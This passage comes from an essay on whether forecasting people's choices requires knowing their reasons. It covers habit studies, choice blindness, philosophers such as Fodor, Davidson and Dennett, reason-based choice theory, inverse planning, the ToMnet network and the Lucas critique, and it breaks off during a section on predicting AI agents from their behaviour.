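Asking people what they intend to do improves forecasts of seat-belt use by only about 4 percentage points. It improves forecasts of blood donation by about 32 points, and a forecaster with only the past record would miss most of what can be predicted about donation. Even the best-known evidence for this view therefore supports it for only one kind of behaviour. The exact figures are uncertain because each group contained few results, which varied a great deal.

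The psychologist Icek Ajzen objected that past behaviour may predict well only because researchers measure intentions badly, which makes past behaviour seem to have an influence of its own. Wood and colleagues replied that poor measurement doesn't explain why past behaviour matters most in the settings where habits should form.

That is a fair answer to Ajzen, but it doesn't rule out another explanation. In a stable setting, people's reasons tend to be stable too. A driver who wears a seat belt because she is afraid of a crash will still be afraid next month, so her record reflects a reason she still has. When the setting changes, her reasons may change with it, and her record becomes less informative. This could produce the pattern in the table even if reasons produced every choice. It also fits another result from Ouellette and Wood, in which the correlation between how good or bad people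 thought a behaviour was and what they later did was 0.30 for both frequent and rare behaviours.

### Predicting gym visits and hand-washing from context

Diaries and questionnaires rely on what people report about themselves. For *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation* (2023), Anastasia Buyalskaya and colleagues used automatic records instead. They had over 12 million observations of gym attendance, from check-ins, and over 40 million observations of whether hospital staff cleaned their hands on entering or leaving a room, recorded by the staff's badges. According to Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits*, the data covered more than 30,000 gym-goers over four years and more than 3,000 hospital workers over nearly 100 shifts.

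Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues (2023) describe their method in the study's supplement, *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data*. They fitted a separate penalised regression for each person, of the same general kind that Youyou and colleagues used on Facebook likes, and tested it on a held-out portion of about 15% of that person's record. For gym visits, the predictors were days since the last visit, visits in the past week, the current streak of visits, the day of the week and the month. For hand-washing, the predictors included time since the start of the shift and how often colleagues washed their hands in the same room. None of the predictors described what anyone believed or wanted.

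The researchers then tracked how predictable each person became, and treated the habit as formed once predictability levelled off. Forming the habit took about six months on average for the gym and a few weeks for hand-washing. For 76% of gym-goers, the time since the last visit was an important predictor, and a longer gap made another visit less likely. For hospital workers, the best predictor was how reliably they had washed their hands on the previous shift.

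This is good evidence that context and history can predict repeated behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the behaviour had no reasons behind it, because people can be predictable for a reason. A mother who goes to the gym every Monday because her husband is home to look after the children would look the same in the data as someone who goes automatically on Mondays. The researchers did not measure whether anyone was acting automatically. They also left out gym members with fewer than 365 observations and those who went on fewer than 5% of days, so the results describe fairly committed users.

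A study of toothbrushing suggests a forecaster may not need a theory of habit either. *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems* presents a model that calculates the strength of each person's habit. The model predicted the next day's brushing better than one based on people's own reports of what influenced them, but no better than simple summaries of how often they had brushed before.

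### Whether habits outlast their reasons

The most direct way to test whether a behaviour still depends on a reason is to remove the reason and see whether the behaviour continues. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for food, then let it eat until it is full. If the rat keeps pressing, it can't be because it wants the food. A person's habit that continued under the same test would be a clear case of behaviour without a current reason.

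The evidence that people keep up habits that no longer serve their goals is weak. Buyalskaya and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people who were watching a film, or eating with their usual hand, kept eating stale popcorn after they had had enough. But they also report that nobody has directly replicated the only brain-imaging study to find the effect in people, and that similar experiments have not reliably produced it. Gardner (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, likewise notes that the effect is common in laboratory animals but doesn't reliably replicate with people in real-world settings.

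The gym data give mixed support to the habit view. More predictable gym-goers responded less to a programme that rewarded extra visits, as that view predicts, but people who already go whenever they can would also respond less. When the researchers compared people before and after their habits formed, they found no evidence that they had become less sensitive to rewards.

Most habits also begin with a goal. The review *Time to Form a Habit* reports that becoming a regular flosser depended on people's intention to floss and the specific plans they made, and that habits people chose for themselves grew stronger. Ouellette and Wood add that an automatic action can still serve a purpose. Someone answering a ringing phone doesn't decide which hand to use, but they want to stop the noise and find out who is calling. With practice, people stop being aware of their detailed intentions but keep a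 general one.

A forecaster can ignore that general intention until something interrupts the routine. Ouellette and Wood imagine an office worker who has doughnuts from a vending machine for breakfast. If the machine is empty one day, the worker has to think, and may go to a café and eat something healthier instead of looking for doughnuts in the next building. A record of doughnut purchases is little help in predicting that choice.

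It is often hard to tell why a change of setting alters behaviour. When officials in Los Angeles County merged voting precincts, turnout at the polls fell, and extra postal votes made up only part of the loss. The familiar polling place may have been triggering people to vote, or the new one may have been further away, giving some people a reason to decide against the trip. Buyalskaya and colleagues treat it as an open question whether such changes break habits by removing cues or by changing costs and opportunities.

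### Explaining a choice afterwards

Research on habits often depends on people's ability to observe their own minds. Buyalskaya and colleagues cite a review of 136 health studies, 88% of which measured habit with a questionnaire that includes items such as "I do this behavior without thinking." The second argument for the view is that people can't be trusted to report on their own thinking, so it undermines some of the evidence for the first.

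The classic source for this argument is a 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, shoppers inspected four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers talked about the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

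Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly cause such a choice, just as an outsider would. To test this, they asked students to read a job applicant's file and rate her on several qualities. The researchers varied details such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. Except when they rated her intelligence, the students were poor at saying which details had influenced them. Their answers closely matched the guesses of other students who had not read the file, which suggests that both groups relied on common beliefs about what makes people like somebody.

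In a 2014 review, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that many claims about unconscious influence rest on poor tests of awareness. They said that researchers should ask about whatever drove the decision, ask soon afterwards, and use questions sensitive enough to pick up what people know. The stocking study fails the first requirement because nobody asked shoppers what rule they used to compare the pairs. Shoppers probably looked along the row from left to right, comparing each pair with the best so far. If a shopper's rule was to prefer the latest pair unless it was worse, she would end up with the rightmost pair, and she would be correct to say that she hadn't chosen it for its position.

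The objection is a good one, though it relies on a guess about how the shoppers decided. The stockings in the study were also all the same, so nobody could have had a good reason to choose one over another. Whatever determined the shoppers' choices may matter much less when the options differ.

### Choice blindness

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University found a way to detect false explanations without knowing what had caused the choice. In an experiment published in 2005, they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. On some trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed the swap immediately on 13% of these trials, and on no more than 26% even counting everyone who later said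 they had suspected something. On the rest, they explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. Some pointed to features, such as earrings, that only the wrong face had.

The team called this choice blindness and later found it elsewhere. In a supermarket, shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and then unknowingly sampled the other while explaining their choice. They detected fewer than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even for flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. In a 2012 study of moral opinions, the researchers secretly reversed two statements on a questionnaire that people had just filled in. Of the 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view, and many argued for it.

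These experiments show that a fluent and sincere explanation does not prove that the person is describing what moved them. They provide much less evidence about the original choice, which each person made before the swap. The false explanation was for a choice they had never made. Someone may have picked the first woman because she looked kind, then praised the second woman's earrings because hers was the photograph in their hand. People may also have had only a slight preference, or have trusted the experimenter more than their own memory.

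### When people report their reasons accurately

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of choices people had actually made. Each participant chose 100 times between two homes to rent, or between two films. Every option had values on nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Afterwards, participants rated how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the same weights from the choices alone and compared these estimates with the participants' ratings.

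The reports were fairly accurate. For the average participant, reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 in the study of films. Around half of the participants in the studies of homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but when single-attribute users were excluded from all three studies, the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were less good at describing how they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had used a simplifying rule. Earlier researchers assumed that everyone weighs up all the attributes, but only 40% of these participants did, so those researchers may have marked some accurate reports as wrong.

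Morris and colleagues also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. To make the test harder for the participants, they showed observers all of another person's choices and paid them for accurate guesses about that person's weights. The observers were still less accurate than the people who had made the choices. This suggests that people know something about their own choices that they don't get from watching themselves or from common beliefs. A group of decision scientists had expected the participants to do worse than they did.

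Accurate reporting was easier in this task than it often is, because the attributes were on the screen and the questions came right after 100 similar choices. The questions also did not cover influences outside the list, such as whether a home appeared on the left or the right. People may be good at saying how they weighed the considerations they were shown but bad at noticing influences they would never have thought of as considerations, so Nisbett and Wilson could also be partly right.

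### From unreliable explanations to no reasons at all

People could still act for reasons even if their explanations were much worse than Morris and colleagues found. The corrupt finance minister who taxes sugary drinks to help her husband's company might tell everyone, and even come to believe, that she did it for the children. Her explanation would be false, but she would still have a reason, and a forecaster could infer it from her votes. Morris and colleagues likewise estimated attribute weights from choices alone.

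Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist at the University of Warwick, goes further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), arguing that people have no stored motives to find. He starts with vision. People feel that they see a whole scene in detail, but the eye picks up fine detail only in a small area around the point they are looking at. When they wonder about another part, they look at it and get the answer so quickly that they seem to have known it all along. Chater thinks beliefs and desires work the same way. When somebody asks what you want, he argues, your brain makes up an answer on the spot and you mistake it for something you have looked up. He takes choice blindness as evidence, since people with a stored preference should be able to check their explanation against it and notice the mismatch.

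Chater compares real people with characters in novels. There is no fact about what Anna Karenina wanted when she threw herself under the train, beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater claims that if she had been a real woman and had survived, her own account would have been only another interpretation, and no psychologist could have uncovered the true one.

Choice blindness is doubtful evidence that many choices have no reasons behind them, because people can fail to check a preference that they have. The results for rare behaviours, such as blood donation and voting, are also hard to reconcile with pure improvisation. People in those studies stated their intentions about 80 days before the researchers measured what they did, and the two still correlated at 0.67, so something must have lasted in between.

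Chater answers that people stay recognisably themselves because they remember what they have thought and done before and use it as a precedent. Johansson and Hall found evidence for such an effect in later work, where people who had accepted the wrong photograph tended to prefer that face when they chose again.

This answer makes his position much less radical for a forecaster. A reason can move someone to choose even if it wasn't stored in their mind beforehand. If a woman decides on the spot to give blood because she remembers how a transfusion saved her father, she acts for a reason, even if she has only just formed it. Ascribing a lasting motive to her might also be justified simply because it predicts well, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued about beliefs and desires in general. And on Chater's own account, if she said two months ago that she wanted to give blood for her father's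 sake, that statement is now one of the precedents she will draw on, so knowing about it would help a forecaster.

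## The view that prediction depends on reasons

A forecaster who knows that a woman wants to give blood for her father's sake can predict that she will go to the clinic and that she will look for another one if it is closed. Many philosophers think that most successful predictions of human conduct depend on knowing the person's reasons in this way. They think people predict each other's choices by working out what others believe and want, and that any forecaster who did as well across as many situations would have to do something similar.

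### Fodor and the lecture in Arizona

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a well-known defence of this view in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He imagines that a stranger phones him in New York from Arizona and invites him to lecture the following Tuesday. Fodor accepts and says he will be on the 3 p.m. flight. Days later, both men are at the airport. The stranger could predict this just by assuming that Fodor meant what he said, wanted to give the lecture and believed that the flight would get him there. Physics is far more precise, but it is no practical help in finding out where Fodor's body will be next Thursday, and the best way to find out is to ask him.

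The forecast fails if the airline cancels the flight. Fodor replied that generalisations in other sciences also hold only when nothing interferes. For example, a winding river wears away the outer bank of a bend unless it dries up or someone builds a concrete wall there.

Someone who relies on correlates can also account for the meeting. People who say they will catch a flight usually do, and a computer could learn that from records of calls and boardings without any information about what a lecture is. This works best when the promise takes a familiar form. Suppose Fodor had said that he would come unless his daughter's school moved its play to Tuesday. If the stranger then heard that the play had moved, he could still predict correctly, even if nobody had made that promise before. He would combine what Fodor wants with what Fodor has learned, and a list of past promises is a poor substitute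 for doing so.

Fodor explained the success of such forecasts by treating everyday psychology as a rough scientific theory in which beliefs and desires are inner causes of action. Gall (2014) argues in *Commonsense Psychology* that this view is mistaken. If she is right, the stranger's forecast may be as good as Fodor claims without showing that beliefs and desires cause anything.

### Davidson on reasons as causes

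Whether reasons cause choices matters to a forecaster, because the cause of a choice determines what would have changed it. Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, argued from the 1960s onwards that they do. In his account, a reason for an action has two parts. One is a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, such as wanting to light up the room. The other is a belief that this action is of that kind, such as believing that flipping the switch will light it up.

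Davidson's main argument starts from the fact that someone can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. Suppose the commuter dislikes the Thursday market and also wants to visit his sister in hospital. Both are reasons to take the bus, but he takes it only because of his sister. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson held that only a causal link can explain why a person acted on one of their reasons rather than another.

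A forecaster who is wrong about a person's reasons can still predict his choices correctly for months. Suppose a man takes the bus instead of the train every day. One forecaster thinks he does it to visit his sister in hospital, and another thinks he does it to avoid the market. Both will predict the bus until his sister goes home. After that, the first will expect him to take the train, while the second will still expect him to take the bus.

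Davidson only partly supports the view that prediction depends on reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denied that any strict laws allow mental events to be predicted from physical states or from other mental states. Reasons may therefore affect what people do without allowing precise forecasts. His argument also allows that something merely correlated with the cause of an action could predict the action just as well, as long as the two continue to occur together.

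### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett defended the importance of reasons without the same reliance on inner causes. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares three strategies for prediction. Someone taking the physical stance predicts from what a thing is made of and how such materials behave, as a cook does who knows what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone taking the design stance assumes that a thing will do what it was designed to do. They can expect an alarm clock to ring at the time shown without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

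The intentional stance has four steps. The forecaster decides to treat something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world, works out what it ought to want, and predicts that it will pursue those aims based on those beliefs. By default, the forecaster assumes that people know every truth that matters to their interests and that they have had a chance to learn. False beliefs and strange desires need a special explanation. This is why hardly anyone believes a man who watched somebody load a gun and then says he didn't know it was loaded.

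The strategy seldom predicts one exact action. A chess player usually has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, so the strategy rules out most of them. It can't predict exactly which shares a trader will buy, but it may allow a confident prediction that she won't buy utility shares today.

Dennett also claims that anything this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs. He anticipates the objection that this would include a lectern, since one could say that it stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. He answers that this adds nothing, because everybody already knew the lectern would stay put and the beliefs were chosen to fit that fact. The same criticism applies to an economist who assigns the bus a higher utility than the train only after seeing the commuter board the bus.

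### The Martian who predicts everything

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder case, in which Martians are so good at physics that they can predict everything people do by calculating the paths of particles. The Martians don't need to think of anyone as believing or wanting anything, so it seems that people have beliefs only from the point of view of less clever observers.

Dennett accepts that his imagined Martians could predict every detail, including the finger movements of a stockbroker phoning in an order for 500 General Motors shares. He argues that they would still miss a real pattern in the market if they didn't see that many different movements count as placing that order. The broker could have moved his fingers differently, or another person could have placed the order, and the effect on the market would have been the same.

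He then imagines a contest between a Martian and a human. Mrs Gardner answers the phone, and they hear her say that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating a vast number of physical events, including the braking that prevents a crash five miles from the house, so the human's success looks like magic to it.

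Dennett makes a good argument that beliefs and desires belong to a real pattern, and that people with ordinary powers of calculation can use this pattern to forecast events they could never work out from physics. The argument doesn't show that accurate prediction requires modelling reasons, since Dennett grants that his Martian could, in principle, predict perfectly without doing so.

The example also has little bearing on a predictor that uses correlates. Unlike the Martian, such a predictor has no detailed physics and relies on patterns in phrases, habits and purchases. From a few thousand recorded calls, a computer could learn that a car usually arrives in the drive after someone says "home within the hour". Dennett himself allows for strategies that work although nobody knows why. He points out that if astrology worked, which it doesn't, astrologers might have no idea why.

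The stockbroker example suggests testing such a predictor by varying the details while keeping the beliefs and desires the same. Mr Gardner might send a text message, or ask a neighbour to pass on the news. A computer that had learned only the phrase would miss these cases. One that handled them all would at least group together events that involve the same beliefs and desires, whatever was happening inside it.

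### Reasons in a formal theory of choice

The economist Franz Dietrich and the philosopher Christian List have developed a method for calculating what someone will choose, which neither Fodor nor Dennett provides. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013) derives a person's preferences from their motivating reasons and a "weighing relation" between different combinations of reasons. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016) extends the theory to choices that vary with the situation.

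The view that prediction depends on reasons responds to a problem with standard choice theory, which explains choices by ranking the options. If someone always takes apples over bananas, the theory ranks apples higher for that person. But the ranking covers only fruit the person has already encountered, so it can't predict how they would choose when offered a new one, such as a pear. A ranking also explains little about the choices it does cover. If a teacher could have been a banker, saying that she preferred teaching doesn't explain much. She would explain more by adding that she sees teaching as a contribution to society and banking as a way to make money, and that she cares more about contributing to society.

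In the newer theory, each option has many properties, and only some of them matter to the person in a given context. A shopper may care whether a yoghurt is low in fat but not whether its label has an odd number of letters. If *P(x, K)* is the set of all the properties that option *x* has in context *K*, and *M(K)* is the set of properties that motivate the person there, the person perceives the option as the overlap between the two:

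$$x_K = P(x,K) \cap M(K)$$

The weighing relation, written ≥, ranks these bundles of properties. The person chooses an option whose bundle ranks at least as high as every other bundle on offer:

$$C(K) = \{x \in K : x_K \geq y_K \text{ for every } y \in K\}$$

Some properties depend on what else is available. Dietrich and List give the example of a polite dinner guest who likes big pieces of fruit but avoids taking the last of a kind. An apple then has the property "polite" when there are two apples in the basket, but not when there is only one.

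Suppose a host has watched such a guest choose from two baskets and wants to predict her choice from a third. The guest has never been offered a pear.

| Basket | How she perceives the apples | How she perceives the other fruit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two big apples, two small bananas | Big, polite | Small, polite | Apple |
| Two small apples, one big banana | Small, polite | Big | Apple |
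| One big apple, two small pears | Big | Small, polite | Pear (predicted) |

The third basket offers the same two bundles as the second, "big" and "small, polite". She chose "small, polite" from the second basket, so the theory predicts she will take a pear. A forecaster who had noticed only that she always takes apples would predict the apple. Both rules fit all her past choices and give different predictions only for the new basket.

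Dietrich and List prove that such forecasts are accurate if the same reasons continue to explain the person's choices in the new context and nothing new there changes which properties matter. These conditions can easily fail. Another of their guests is just as polite until someone puts out chocolate-covered fruit, whose smell makes him forget his manners and take the biggest piece. A host who had never served him chocolate could not foresee this.

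The host also can't tell from the theory which reasons are the right ones. "She likes apples" fits the same mathematical form, with "apple" as the only property that matters. Dietrich and List acknowledge that different explanations can fit the same choices, and argue that a psychologically realistic one is more likely to hold in new contexts because it doesn't fit the old ones by coincidence. This is plausible, but it concerns which properties to use. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes the theory as a rebranded and more flexible version of multi-attribute utility theory, an older method that scores options by their attributes. A statistician could fit a similar model without thinking of the attributes as anyone's reasons, and would get the same forecast for the pears if the attributes included "last of its kind".

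### Working backwards from actions to reasons

To predict choices from a person's reasons, a forecaster has to find out what those reasons are. The forecaster can ask, though people sometimes misreport their reasons. Another option is to use inverse planning, a form of Bayesian theory of mind, to infer the person's beliefs and desires from their actions, on the assumption that they plan sensibly.

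Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested this method with a story about food trucks. A hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean truck. He walks past it and round a building to look at a second parking space, where he finds a Lebanese truck, so he turns back and eats at the Korean one. Most observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be there, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

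The model reaches the same conclusion with Bayes' rule. It breaks the probability of an action into steps that follow the agent from seeing to believing to acting:

$$\Pr(\text{mind, situation} \mid \text{action}) \propto \Pr(\text{action} \mid \text{new beliefs, desires}) \times \Pr(\text{new beliefs} \mid \text{percepts, old beliefs}) \times \Pr(\text{percepts} \mid \text{situation}) \times \Pr(\text{old beliefs, desires, situation})$$

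The probability of an action rises with its expected benefit, after subtracting the cost of walking:

$$\Pr(\text{action}) \propto e^{\beta \times \text{expected utility}}$$

The higher *β* is, the more often the agent takes the best action. Suppose *β* is 1 and going straight to the Korean truck is worth 4 points to the student. Checking the far space is worth 5 points if he likes Mexican food best and 2 if he likes Korean food best, so he would check it 73% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. An observer who thought the two preferences equally likely, and then saw him walk round the building to check the far space, should be 86% sure that he prefers Mexican food.

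In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of this type and rated what the agent wanted and had believed. In the second, 176 people worked out where three hidden food carts were from the path of someone who could see them. Baker and colleagues compared these judgements with the full model, two versions that each lacked a part, and a "cue-based" model. The cue-based model linked movements directly to mental states, for example by treating movement towards a truck as a sign of wanting it. The table gives the correlations with people's judgements.

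| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model did clearly better on desires. On beliefs, simple cues did just as well, but their predictions fell mostly into two clusters and missed finer differences between scenes. The cue-based model also needed 10 weights for the first experiment and 48 new ones for the second, while the planning model needed little adjustment for the second.

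These results are about how people interpret others, and they are weaker evidence about forecasting choices. The agent was a moving triangle, and the researchers scored each model on whether it agreed with the observers, so they did not test predictions of a real person's choices. Baker and colleagues note that people may assume others act rationally in situations where they don't. A model could therefore match observers closely and still forecast badly. The cue-based model was also very simple, so its failure does not show how a large one trained on far more data would perform.

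### A network that learned goals from behaviour

The planning model contained beliefs and desires because its designers put them there. A year later, in *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) at Google's AI labs DeepMind and Google Brain asked whether a neural network could learn something similar just by predicting behaviour. They called their network ToMnet, after "theory of mind", the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute mental states to others.

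ToMnet predicted the behaviour of simulated agents moving around small grids that contained walls and coloured objects. One part of it condensed an agent's behaviour in past episodes into a short list of numbers, a second did the same for the current episode, and a third used both lists to predict what the agent would do next. Training rewarded only accurate predictions. In one experiment, each agent had its own preferences among four objects and took the best route to satisfy them. The researchers never gave ToMnet those preferences. When they limited its description of each agent to two numbers, the descriptions still grouped the agents by favourite object, even if ToMnet had been trained to predict only the next move.

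This is evidence that a system can learn to encode goals without anyone labelling them. But the experiment made that outcome likely, because the agents differed only in how they valued the objects, and a two-number summary of an agent could hardly have included anything more useful than those values. Real people also differ in habits, knowledge, income and much else, so the most useful summary of a person might be a mixture of these differences that doesn't correspond to any reason.

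Rabinowitz and colleagues also adapted a test that psychologists use with children. An agent saw its favourite object, then walked away to reach another target. Sometimes the objects swapped places while the agent was too far away to notice. ToMnet could see the whole grid, but it correctly predicted that the agent would usually head back to the old location, as if the agent falsely believed the object was still there. The pattern was much the same when ToMnet had never seen a swap in training.

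ToMnet's performance is impressive, but a simpler rule could explain much of it. In these grids, only changes near an agent affected its next move. A network that had learned to ignore distant changes would make many of the same predictions without representing what the agent believed. The researchers had to train ToMnet on the agents' own belief reports to get explicit statements about beliefs, and they expected such data to be much scarcer for people.

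In 2021, Tianmin Shu and colleagues compared the two approaches using AGENT, their set of animated scenes that test whether a model understands goals, obstacles and effort. A network based on ToMnet did well on scenes like those in its training but had difficulty with different ones. An inverse-planning model transferred better, partly because it had built-in knowledge of planning and physics. Systems such as AutoToM have since automated much of the design work that inverse planning used to require. Many researchers have moved on to language models, which they can train on records of what real people said and chose.

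### How people predict one another

Most of these arguments assume that people predict one another's behaviour by thinking about beliefs and desires. Dennett wrote that they do so "all the time" and that nobody yet knows another way to predict behaviour from beliefs and desires. The philosopher Kristin Andrews disputes how much everyday prediction works this way. In *Do Apes Read Minds?* (2012), she argues that people use many methods, including stereotypes, personality traits, knowledge of the situation and extrapolation from past behaviour.

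Ordinary examples support her. A diner expects the waiter to bring a menu because that is what waiters do, and would expect it whether the waiter loved the job or was planning to resign. Someone whose friend is always twenty minutes late will book a table for half past seven and tell the friend to come at seven. The commuter's neighbours may expect to see him on the Thursday bus because he is always on it, and the travel app makes its forecast in roughly the same way. If people often predict well like this, the success that impressed Fodor is weaker evidence for beliefs and desires than he thought.

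Evan Westra offers a way to reconcile traits and stereotypes with reasons. He places them in an "action-prediction hierarchy", with ideas about someone's character near the top. We use these ideas to infer what the person probably believes and wants, and then use those beliefs and desires to predict what the person will do. A stereotype supplies a set of traits at the top of the hierarchy. Suppose a librarian thinks a new visitor is shy. She infers that he would like to be left alone, and so expects him to choose the desk in the corner.

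Westra's account and a direct link from shyness to corner desks give the same forecast on a normal day, but different forecasts if a noisy school group is sitting in the corner. On Westra's account, the librarian can work out that a shy visitor will now prefer the front of the room, while a librarian relying on the direct link would still predict the corner. People do make adjustments like this, which suggests that traits often work through beliefs and desires. It doesn't follow that they always do, and the extra step seems unnecessary for the waiter and the late friend.

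Defenders of this view can also fall back on the narrower claim, which Andrews largely accepts, that people start to look for reasons when someone does something unexpected or breaks a rule. If a careful nurse walks into a room without cleaning her hands, her colleagues will want to know why. If a patient was choking, they will expect her to clean her hands as usual at the next door, and they won't think badly of her. If she has stopped believing that hand-washing prevents infection, they will expect her to skip it again, and the ward manager will want to talk to her.

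Part of this reply is about justification. The manager would need the nurse's reason to judge her fairly even if a computer could forecast every time she washed her hands. The importance of reasons for fair judgment therefore doesn't make them necessary for prediction.

The part about surprise does bear on prediction, and average accuracy can hide how much. Suppose the commuter takes the bus on 97 of 100 Thursdays, and on the other three he travels differently because the hospital has sent his sister to a clinic near the railway station for tests. A forecaster who always predicts the bus is right 97% of the time, while one who knows about his sister and hears about the tests could be right every time. Knowing his reason could add only three percentage points of accuracy, but the gain would cover all the days on which he breaks his routine.

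## What happens to predictions when conditions change

The commuter breaks his routine on only three Thursdays in a hundred, so a forecaster who doesn't know about his sister loses little accuracy. Not knowing people's reasons can reduce accuracy much more when prices or options change for many people at once.

Suppose 100 customers of a café all order oat milk, though they all prefer the taste of cow's milk. Sixty of them order it because they can't digest lactose, the sugar in cow's milk. The other 40 order it because it is the cheapest milk on the menu. A predictor that relies on past orders forecasts oat milk for everyone, with 100% accuracy. If the café then raises the price of oat milk above that of cow's milk, the 40 switch and the predictor's accuracy falls to 60%. If the café instead keeps its prices and adds lactose-free cow's milk at the same price as ordinary cow's milk, the 60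 switch, the 40 stay with the cheapest milk, and accuracy falls to 40%. More past orders would not have helped the predictor, because the two groups had placed identical orders.

People who think correlates are enough would expect better records to solve the problem. Those who think people make many choices without reasons would expect some of the 40 to keep ordering oat milk out of habit, at least for a while, whatever it costs. Those who think prediction depends on reasons would say the forecaster has to find out about digestion and price.

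### Learning the responses without the reasons

The café's till recorded each customer's orders through a loyalty card. Suppose the café had charged more for oat milk for a week in spring and offered lactose-free milk for a week in autumn.

| | Ordinary week | Oat milk dearer | Lactose-free milk on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers 1 to 60 | Oat | Oat | Lactose-free |
| Customers 61 to 100 | Oat | Cow's | Oat |

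A predictor that only stores this table will be right about all 100 customers the next time either change happens. It models the customers' reasons in the as-if sense, but its makers could have built it without thinking about lactose or budgets.

It could even predict what newcomers will do. Suppose nearly all the customers who buy the café's dairy-free cake are among the 60. They buy both the cake and oat milk because of their digestion, so the cake doesn't cause them to order oat milk. A newcomer who buys the cake will still probably switch to lactose-free milk when it arrives. Buying the cake remains a useful predictor after this change because it is correlated with the reason for the choice.

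*Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* compared predictors that used only features with a causal influence on the outcome with predictors that used every available feature. The predictors with every feature were more accurate in every test, both in the domain where they were trained and in new ones. The causal predictors also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to a new domain. Correlates like the cake may help to explain this surprising result. The study used existing datasets and did not change anyone's prices or options, so it is limited evidence about cases like the café. But it counts against the idea that a forecaster should use only causes.

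The stored table has no column for a week in which the café both raises the price of oat milk and introduces lactose-free milk. Someone who knows the customers' reasons can work out that nobody will order oat milk that week. A statistician could correctly predict the same result by assuming that each change moves the same customers as it did on its own. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because ten changes that the café can either make or not make give 1,024 possible combinations, and it will never try them all.

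Choices are harder to predict when an option is new. Suppose the café starts selling tablets that help people digest lactose. A forecaster who knows about the 60 can guess that many of them will buy a tablet and order ordinary cow's milk. The café's till records give no basis for that guess, though records from another café that already sells the tablets might.

### The Lucas critique

Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique, after a 1976 article by Robert Lucas. Governments at the time used large statistical models, fitted to past data, to forecast the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that the patterns in the data depended on how people had responded to the old policies. A new policy changes what people expect, so it can change the patterns the forecast relies on.

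Suppose a government has sent households a surprise £1,000 three times, and each time they spent about £100 that year and saved the rest. If the government then promises £1,000 every year, a forecaster who extrapolates from the earlier payments will predict £100 of extra spending a year. But households that believe the promise may spend nearly all of each payment, because they don't need to save it for later years. They still want a steady standard of living, and that aim now leads them to spend more.

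Lucas's best-known criticism concerned the finding that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which seemed to mean that a government could increase employment by raising inflation. If firms hire more only because rising prices surprise them, the extra jobs will disappear once firms expect the inflation.

His remedy was to model what a policy leaves unchanged, such as what people want, and derive their behaviour from that. Economists call such models structural. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) mentions Daniel McFadden's 1974 forecast of demand for BART, then a new rapid transit system in the San Francisco Bay Area. An unopened railway has no journey records, but a forecaster can estimate from existing journeys how much people will pay to save ten minutes and apply that estimate to the new trains.

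The Lucas critique is a strong objection to extrapolating from a single policy, but a weaker one when the forecaster has records of many policies. A forecaster who had seen how people respond to both surprise payments and regular ones could learn the two responses directly, as in the example of the café's till. A structural model can also fail, either because the economist is wrong about what people want or because the policy changes what they want.

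### What past behaviour allows an observer to rule out

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can infer about an AI agent's choices in new conditions from its choices in old ones. They assume that the agent acts as if it had an internal model of what causes what, and takes whichever decision the model rates highest. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct for the conditions in which it learned. The observer can see the agent's situation, its decisions and how well they turned out, and has seen it try every decision, but can't see the internal model.

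Something then fixes one feature of the world at a particular value. The observer can rule out a decision *d\** if some other decision *d* passes this test:

$$\frac{m\,p}{p+q} - \frac{m^*p^*+q^*}{p^*+q^*} > 0$$

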